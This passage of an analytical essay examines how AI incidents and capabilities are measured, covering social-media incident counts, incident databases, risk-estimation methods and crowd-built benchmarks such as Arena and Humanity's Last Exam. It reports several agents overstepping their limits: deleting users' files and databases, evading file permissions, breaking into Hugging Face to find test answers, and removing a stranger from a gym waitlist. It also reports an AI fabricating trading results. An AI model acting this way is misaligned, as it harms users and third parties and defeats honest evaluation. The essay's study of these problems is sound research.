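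Users may also have begun to document incidents better, so the rise in the share of screened posts scoring 5 or more, from 0.2% to 0.6%, doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems misbehaved more. For example, a developer's October post saying "my agent went rogue" with a joke picture would have scored 2 at most, but if the same developer posted the agent's command log in February, that post might have scored 5. Dividing by the number of posts doesn't correct for better documentation.

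Faked transcripts are a weaker explanation. If a constant share of posts were fakes, they would inflate both months' counts by the same proportion and leave the growth rate unchanged. Misread transcripts are probably more common than faked ones, and they may have increased as more people heard about scheming. In several of the published examples, the AI confesses. One said it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". The user can check that the results were invented, but the confession is poor evidence of a motive, because a language model asked why it did something will usually give a plausible reason, whether or not it is the real one. The researchers themselves say that the most harmful cases, such as deleted databases, could have happened because an AI misunderstood its instructions.

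Publicity can also inflate incident counts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about a single event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails. The researchers counted it once, but they couldn't remove its effect on other users, some of whom may have posted about a misbehaving agent only because they had just read about this one.

Reports of misbehaving agents grew much faster than general complaints about AI. This is most likely because far more people were using agents, and partly because documentation and publicity improved. The data doesn't show that a typical agent became more likely to misbehave, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't separate these causes.

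### The counts since March

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, bringing the year's total to 1,664, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presented the July figure as a record. July may be a record for a calendar month, but there were already 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 in July and 5.3 in June. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter, also describes a peak in March, a decline over the following months and then a surge.

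People almost certainly didn't halve their use of AI agents between March and June, so the count fell because either agents became much safer, users became less inclined to post about them, or the Observatory's collection changed. If users had simply lost interest in posting, renewed interest could have doubled the July count without any change in the agents.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to find the answers to a test. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in drew wider attention to AI systems escaping control. Users of GPT-5.6 Sol were also posting about deleted files that month. Daily counts would help to separate these explanations for any increase in reports, because an increase that began before the Hugging Face story broke couldn't be due to it.

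### What news and social media leave out

The AI Incident Database grows much more slowly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and Atherton counted another 148 between May and July. Those figures cover every kind of AI and include some older events. The Observatory recorded more incidents in July alone, from one platform and about one kind of problem.

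Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database held only a small fraction of their incidents. They attributed this to its reliance on the press, which prefers novel or emotional stories and those involving deaths, so it is unlikely to cover an agent that evades a file permission. That is surely part of the reason, but the Observatory also has a lower threshold for inclusion. It accepts one user's screenshot of an agent that broke a rule and did no damage, which the database's editors would normally reject. We therefore can't use the gap between the two counts to work out how many harmful incidents the press missed.

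Posts on X are also a biased sample. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases. Developers can read an agent's logs and recognise when it has ignored an instruction, while a teacher or nurse might see only a strange result. Many employees also aren't allowed to post screenshots from work.

Some victims never learn that an AI was involved. In a case reported by Eastern Eye, an Australian's OpenClaw agent got its user into a popular gym class by removing another member from the waiting list. That member had no way of knowing why they lost their place. This problem especially affects searches for covert behaviour, because users who are successfully deceived don't post about it. The Observatory's count could therefore fall if AI systems became better at hiding what they do.

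The volume of incident news is also a poor substitute for an incident rate. According to the OECD monitor, incidents have been getting more media attention but make up a falling share of all AI news. That share would fall if AI became safer or if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

### One event, many records

Pooling reports widens coverage, but counting the same event twice can undo most of that gain. The Observatory removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts whose summaries used similar words, which reduced 895 posts to 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if the posts were within 60 days of each other and shared some wording, which left 690 groups. Finally, the team inspected every group of three or more posts, apparently with help from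 Claude Opus 4.6, and ended with 698 incidents.

The inspection was needed because separate incidents can be merged by mistake, and one incident can be counted several times. The software had combined six reports of Claude deleting data, but they came from six users who had lost different things, including a mobile app's directory and a Downloads folder, so the team separated them. The team also split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. But by its own descriptions, two of those posts were about the deletion of a production database, two seem to concern the loss of one codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several companies' failures. These few errors barely affect the total, but they show that even a careful reader can struggle to decide what counts as one incident.

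Removing duplicates also shows how little corroboration there is. The nine most discussed incidents account for 161 of the 895 posts. That leaves 734 posts for the other 689 incidents, so at least 644 of the 698 incidents appear in only one post.

Combining whole databases adds to the difficulty. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD monitor as they stood in early September 2026. They first removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. They then grouped records of the same event across the three sources, counting a continuing episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. This produced 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the two human-edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

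For 1,901 of these, the companies involved had filed reports with the US financial regulator both before and after the incident. Half of these incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed to investors, and companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their filings. Public databases thus record many incidents that these mandatory filings omit, which is unsurprising because companies have to tell investors only about risks that matter financially.

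A new German register, ai-incidents.eu, opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database. The Austrian newspaper Heute points out that several records may describe the same event. The register's total is nearly three times that of Allmendinger and colleagues, but some of its sources cover other things, such as invented citations in court cases, so the difference does not measure duplication.

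One source can even record news of another source's count as a new incident. In August 2026 the OECD monitor filed a news story about the Observatory's July figures as an incident titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The monitor's automatic justification was that the article described multiple harms that had already happened. That one record stands for more than 300 incidents, some of which the monitor may already have listed separately. Adding the two sources' counts together would count those incidents again.

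False reports spread in the same way. Another OECD entry, from July, is based on a viral Reddit post about a software company that supposedly laid off over 90% of its developers because of Claude Fable 5. If three other collections copied that entry, a merged database might show four records of one unconfirmed event.

Recorded overlap between databases can help estimate the total number of incidents. Suppose one database holds 100 agent-caused deletions, another holds 200, and 20 appear in both. The second database then contains 20% of the first one's cases. If the two were compiled independently, it probably contains about 20% of all cases, which suggests a total of 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. AI databases aren't independent, though, because viral posts become news stories, so databases that draw on either source often include the same incidents. This makes the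 overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

### Turning counts into estimates of risk

Two proposals from 2026 try to get from counts to something a regulator could act on. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and use separately for two periods, then compare how fast each has grown. They begin by fixing a precise question, which names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what time. They then use the best of four tiers of evidence:

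- a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports;
- an estimate that combines several partial sources;
- a range from experts;
- no estimate at all.

An analyst must abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. Among the further examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams went unclassified, partly because nobody records failed attacks.

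Their main example asks how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| OECD cases without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
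| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

The estimates suggest that the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33% even as the harm grew, whereas the raw counts suggest a rapidly worsening problem. Mengesha and colleagues call growing harm with a falling rate "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give this pattern a 59% chance of being right, a rise in the harm rate a 10% chance, and changes too small to classify a 32% chance.

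This is a large improvement on counting news stories, but the fall in the harm rate comes from one source, OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations by assuming that a constant 0.15% of weekly users had such conversations, a figure OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. They then estimated harm by multiplying that number by the share of responses that OpenAI had graded as undesirable in its own tests. Dividing harm by conversations cancels out the number of users, so the harm rate is OpenAI's assessment of its own models, weighted by when people used them and extended to every other company's chatbots. If companion chatbots popular with teenagers did worse, the method would miss it.

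Abraham and colleagues take their approach from public health, where officials during the COVID-19 pandemic had to act on case counts they knew were incomplete. They sort each type of incident into one of six phases: no evidence yet, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic but mitigated, and rare because of mitigation. Statistical software first adjusts the counts for reporting delays, the amount of use and media attention. Experts then interpret the results using what they know about the technology. The experts are essential because the software alone can't recover the phases from press coverage, as the comparison with California's compulsory crash reports showed.

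Self-driving cars show why the amount of use matters. The number of incidents in the press-based record was roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall, though the data was too sparse to be confident about the fall. Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports and identified the main turning points themselves, including the arrival of the company Cruise on California's roads in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. They consider two of these turning points to match important shifts in the compulsory data. The match is loose, because the nearest shifts the software found there were in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers had also already analysed the compulsory data, so a stricter test would use experts who had never seen it.

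Abraham and colleagues' second example, deepfakes, has no compulsory record. As a stand-in for use, they counted bookmarks of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and gave older bookmarks less weight. By this count, the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, those months were "endemic but mitigated". The researchers chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because no one had shown that any countermeasure had reduced the risk. Their reason is sensible, but the two labels call for opposite responses from a government. The obvious next step is to give several panels the same record separately and see whether they choose the same phase.

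### Harm that accumulates

Pooling can also reveal harm that nobody would notice case by case. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight tests for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried them on ten cases. One test is whether an incident shares a cause with earlier ones. If it does, reviewers assess the whole group together.

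Four of the ten cases depended at least partly on this test, including two in which each separate event looked fairly minor. In one, Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour at its peak, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but that millions of them would rate 4 or 5. In the other, OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would have triggered a report. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up, and the EU's AI Act has no working method for detecting patterns. EU financial regulation, by contrast, requires banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

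The argument is convincing for harms with a common cause that someone can fix. If six users each lose some files to Claude, each loss is small, but together they give its developer a reason to look for a fault. It is less clear how bad an accumulated harm has to be to count as severe. When Gomez and colleagues applied the numerical definitions in their severity scale, neither the images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any one category. They treated both as severe anyway, partly because regulators had. The ChatGPT figure also includes people who would have been ill without using a chatbot, so it measures how many users are vulnerable rather than how many ChatGPT harmed.

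OpenAI got its figure of 500,000 people by analysing its users' conversations, and an outside group measured Grok's output directly. Neither number came from pooling users' reports. Such reports can suggest that a pattern exists, but measuring it usually takes access to the system.

For ongoing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from banking. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed limit. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to notify a regulator when its agent's rate of unwanted deletions doubled, instead of reporting every deletion or none. This would work only if companies agreed on what to count, and they don't yet. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on psychological risk that use different definitions.

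### How medicine uses voluntary reports

Doctors and regulators have relied on incomplete voluntary reports for decades. Britain's medicines regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and health workers can report a suspected reaction to a drug. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare the Observatory to this scheme, arguing that reports can be useful together even if nobody can verify each one.

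Reports of drug reactions are useful in medicine because regulators don't treat the number of reports as a rate. One common method is to look for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The same calculation would work for AI agents. Suppose a database holds 200 reports about agent A, 60 of them about deleted files, and 1,000 reports about all other agents, 100 of them about deleted files. Deletions make up 30% of the reports about A and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 3.

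This ratio can be calculated without knowing how much people use A. If twice as many people used it, reports of deletions and other complaints would both double, and the ratio would stay at 30%. It would also stay the same if A's users were more likely than others to complain, as long as this was equally true for every kind of problem. But a newspaper story about A deleting files would raise the ratio, and so would an update that fixed A's other faults. In medicine, a high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, and investigators then use patient records and prescription data to find out how many people took the drug and what happened to them.

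AI has no equivalent of those records outside the companies. A model may also be replaced within months, whereas a drug keeps the same ingredients for years. The same model can be much more dangerous with one setting than with another, as the July deletions showed. If users reported only "GPT-5.6 Sol deleted my files", those who had turned off the main protections would be counted with everyone else.

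Following up on a report is also harder for the Observatory than for a medicines regulator, which can write back to ask about the dose or the patient's other drugs. The Observatory removes usernames before anyone reviews a post, which protects people's privacy but makes them harder to contact. Shaffer Shane and colleagues still suggest contacting reporters when a case matters enough. A reporting form could collect the most useful facts at the start, including the model's version, the permissions the user had granted and whether a backup existed.

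## Crowd-made tests and rankings of AI capability

Capability evaluations have an advantage over incident reports because the tester chooses the task and can record the model's version, settings and permissions beforehand. People still have to write the tasks, judge the answers and compare results from different testers, and crowds now help with all three. Specialists submit exam questions, members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and researchers add their results to shared collections.

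### How votes become ratings

The best-known public vote is on Arena, a website that university researchers started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models. The site hides the models' names until after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. By August 2026, the site's text ranking used more than 7.9 million votes about 394 models, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr News.

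Simple win rates would be unfair to a model that had mostly faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model one rating, R. The gap between two ratings determines how often one model should beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of their battles. Software picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. These ratings allow comparisons between models that have never been paired in a battle. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

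In the week to 11 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall ranking with 1,525 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1,507, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). By the formula, Gemini should win about 53% of their battles, and the model in 30th place, with 1,476 points, should beat Gemini 43% of the time. Rankings also differ by task. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten, but GPT-6 Astra was second in the ranking for building web pages.

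One rating per model works less well for comparing closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that battles between related models were more one-sided than their ratings predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 battles that had a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A likely explanation is that related models give such similar answers that voters judge them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the ranking order, but a company that uses the ratings to compare its new model with its old one will tend to underestimate the difference.

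### Crowd votes and expert votes

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the quality of the votes in *Chatbot Arena* by having graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 battles again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they typically spent three to five minutes per battle checking facts. In every battle, GPT-4 Turbo faced a weaker model. The table shows how often two judges preferred the same answer. The kappas are approximate because they are calculated from the published win rates, with every vote counted as a choice of one winner.

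| Judges | Agreement, against Llama 2 13B | Kappa | Agreement, against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

Chiang and colleagues considered the agreement high. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Judging by the kappas, visitors agreed with the experts only weakly, and the experts agreed weakly with each other when the opponent was GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the kappas are imprecise because there were so few battles.

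Even thousands of votes can't average out errors that voters tend to share. Visitors gave GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of its battles against Llama 2 13B, while the two student experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. That is a lead of about 250 rating points from the visitors' votes and 330 to 370 from the students'. Chiang and colleagues think visitors differed from the experts mostly because they made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If visitors overlook errors equally often for every model, the ratings move closer together but stay in the same order, whereas the order can change if some models are better than others at making false statements look convincing.

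Expert panels can also use pairwise voting. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers on research proposals written by AI. AI models that judged the same proposals reached only 60% to 73% agreement with the researchers' overall preferences, so they can't yet replace such a panel. The public didn't vote on these proposals, so the study doesn't show whether a crowd would have done better than the AI judges.

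Voters can also favour an answer for the way it looks. *VisionArena* (2024) examined votes on questions about images and concluded that InternVL2 ranked highest among open models largely because of its style of answering. Arena corrects for this with style control, which adds the length and formatting of the answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation. For example, if model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, it has a 70-point lead. If A's answers are longer, and extra length of that kind is usually worth 50 points, style control reduces the lead to 20 points, which is an expected win rate of 53%.

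Style control can adjust only for features that software measures, so a flattering or overconfident answer may still gain votes. In 2026 Arena added a separate factuality score, which, according to Mehr News, is based on extracting checkable claims from answers and verifying them. This addresses the weakness that the Berkeley students exposed, but it doesn't help visitors who look only at the main ranking.

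### Private tests and published scores

Companies have a strong incentive to please Arena's voters. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised for human preference. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They promised to rank the publicly available version too, and changed their rules.

Meta had also tested many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta variants in a sample of battles from January to March 2025. A company could see each variant's score and release only the best one. Even if all 27 were equally good, their scores would differ by chance. With a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

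Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores will tend to publish the higher one.

The two sides disagree about how much a company gains from testing several variants. The paper by Singh and colleagues gives two different results for its simulation, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that the size of the gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores would differ. Arena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

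The disagreement is partly about what counts as bias. Suppose the 27 variants differ in their true appeal to voters by a typical 15 points, and luck adds a typical error of 10. The winner will then score about 36 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are luck and will disappear as new people vote, but the other 25 will remain because voters prefer that variant.

Arena considers the lasting gain good because the site has helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will instead find the model that Arena's voters like best, even if it is no better for anyone else. The evidence on style suggests this can happen, but neither side measured how much of a typical lead it explains.

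Picking the best-scoring variant raises a company's score less when the variants make the same mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that on tests with fixed questions, 27 related variants offer as much opportunity for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen propose reporting how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive. Most of the leads they examined wouldn't survive even one. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models automatically, 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically reliable even before allowing for hidden attempts.

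Frequent testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiment, making Arena data 70% of a model's training mixture raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by real visitors.

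Both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with.

Arena has adopted some of the suggested changes. Under the rules Arena (2026) published in April, a model that voters tested before its release has only a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired. But companies can still test several anonymous variants, receive the results privately, and leave the scores of abandoned variants unpublished. Willison had criticised Arena's first reply on this point, arguing that publishing these scores would help people judge how well each company builds models.

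### Dishonest votes and close races

The site hides the models' names so that people can't vote for a favourite, but the wording of an answer often reveals which model wrote it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy, given suitable prompts. In a simulation based on past votes, 696 dishonest votes moved the second-placed model to first. The attacker needed about 45,000 battles to cast those votes, because the chosen model appeared in few of them.

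*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rating by voting in battles where that model doesn't appear. If model A has often beaten model C, votes that raise C's rating also raise A's, because A's past wins over C count for more. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred such votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

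Both teams warned the operators and experimented only on copies of the data. Arena already blocked bots and limited how often people could vote, and it was adding logins and tests that are hard for software to pass. In early 2025 it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who votes in line with the published ranking in every battle that doesn't matter to the attack looks much like an honest voter.

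A few honest votes can also determine which model ranks first when scores are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. They had to remove 92 of the 3,355 expert judgements in MT-bench, which uses carefully designed questions, to change its top model.

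Expert judges may well be more consistent, but MT-bench compared only six models, and the leader of a small field is often further ahead. In the same test on basketball results, it took only 17 of 109,892 games to swap the top two teams. A change of leader after two votes therefore doesn't make the whole ranking worthless, but readers should treat models with nearly equal ratings as tied.

Arena's ratings are also purely relative. If voters become stricter, they apply the higher standard to both answers in a battle, so the ratings may not change. A model can lead the ranking and still be unable to do a particular job. Testers need tasks with known answers to find out whether it can.

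### Exams written by a crowd

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on academic subjects from classics to chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, invited specialists around the world to write them, offering $500,000 in prizes and the chance to be named as co-authors. According to the 2025 paper of the same name, software first put each question to several leading AI models and rejected it if they could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions, and the organisers and reviewers chose the final set. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

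Rejecting questions that AI can answer makes the exam hard, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models solve 80% of the other 950, 190 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% (50/240). A five-minute review will miss many of them.

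In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, used an AI agent to compare the official chemistry and biology answers with published research. Human experts checked a sample of the results. The report, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, estimated that research directly contradicted 29% of the answers to questions without images. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, which decay almost at once, and it probably wouldn't be a gas.

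An answer that conflicts with published research isn't necessarily wrong, since the research may be mistaken or may address a slightly different question. The exam's organisers later commissioned their own review of these subjects, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Either figure is high enough to affect how people should read the scores. If 29% of the official answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 71% on that part of the exam. A model that scored 85% would have to be giving some of the same wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the official ones.

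*HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the exam and measures how much the faulty questions had distorted models' scores. It keeps the questions whose answers remain in dispute as a separate set for others to help resolve. Outsiders could make these corrections only because the questions were public, but future models may train on public questions.

For FrontierMath, a test made by a smaller group, Epoch AI commissioned original problems from more than 60 mathematicians, had other mathematicians review them, and kept most of them secret. Early checks of small random samples suggested that between 5% and 10% of the problems had errors. That is lower than either estimate for the chemistry and biology questions, but the tests differ in subject as well as in who wrote them. Mathematicians can often prove that an answer is right, while biologists may have to weigh conflicting studies.

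FrontierMath's scores are also some evidence that most of its official answers are right. AI had matched 94% of them by September 2026, and if it did so by solving the problems correctly, at most 6% of the official answers are wrong. This reasoning fails if a model makes the same mistakes as the problem writers or has seen the answers, and outsiders can't easily check either possibility on a secret test. OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, which Epoch AI didn't make clear at first.

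### Combining results from many testers

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a standard format and a shared repository for test results from leaderboards, papers and the logs of testing software. Each record lists who ran the test, the model, the settings and the scoring method. It can also include the model's answer to each question. If an auditor later finds errors in an exam's answer key, anyone with the models' answers can rescore them without rerunning the test.

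Averaging the results of several tests involves choices that readers may not notice. Yang and Chen examined an equally weighted average of scores from a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions and a school mathematics test with 1,319. About 91% of the random error in the average came from the shorter test, so adding thousands more questions to the longer one would barely have improved the average's precision.

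Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines dozens of tests into one number per model. It uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model, with a test in place of the opponent:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. On a test with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 1, a model with a capability of 3 should score 73%, and one with a capability of 4 should score 88%. Software estimates all these values together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests.

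The calculation assumes that a test is equally difficult for every model, which is false if testers run it differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score. According to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

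A table listing only each model's best score would put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although Fable 5.2 scored higher when both used the standard setup. The index formula would exaggerate the difference further. With a steepness of 1, a score of 70.3% puts a model's capability 0.9 above the test's difficulty, and 79% puts it 1.3 above. No finite capability gives an expected score of 100%, so one result from an adapted setup could greatly inflate a model's estimated capability unless the designers limited its influence.

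GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score allows a fair comparison between models. Its adapted score is better evidence of what the model can do for someone who has built good tools around it, which a regulator worried about misuse also needs to know. A repository should keep both scores and record the setup used for each.

### Reports from outside testers, and tests that must stay closed

People outside AI companies often find faults that no standard test covers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a shared system for reporting these faults, modelled on practice in computer security. Testers would fill in a standard form, and companies would promise not to take legal action against those who followed agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same fault. For example, a prompt that makes one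 chatbot ignore its safety rules may well work on others.

These flaw reports describe hazards rather than incidents. They are easier to check than most users' posts, since another tester can try the same steps on the same version of the model. But a collection of flaw reports, like a collection of incidents, has no denominator. Open competitions, in which people win prizes for making AI systems break their rules, have the same limitation. They are good for showing that a failure is possible, but the number of successful attacks doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it, because contestants try repeatedly and copy methods that work.

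Some tests of dangerous capabilities can't be open to a crowd. A detailed test of whether AI can help someone make a nerve agent or a more contagious virus needs an answer key, which could help an attacker. A test that uses real, unpatched software vulnerabilities could do the same. A small panel that has agreed to keep the material secret has to write and mark such tests.

A closed panel will think of fewer ways to misuse a model than thousands of outsiders would, and nobody outside the panel can spot a wrong official answer. Suppose a company will add safeguards once its model scores 85% on a secret biology test, but 20% of the official answers are wrong. A model that knew every true answer would score only 80%, and the company would wrongly conclude that it didn't need the safeguards. To catch such errors, a second panel could answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the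 official answers. The company could then publish how often the panels disagreed while keeping the questions secret.
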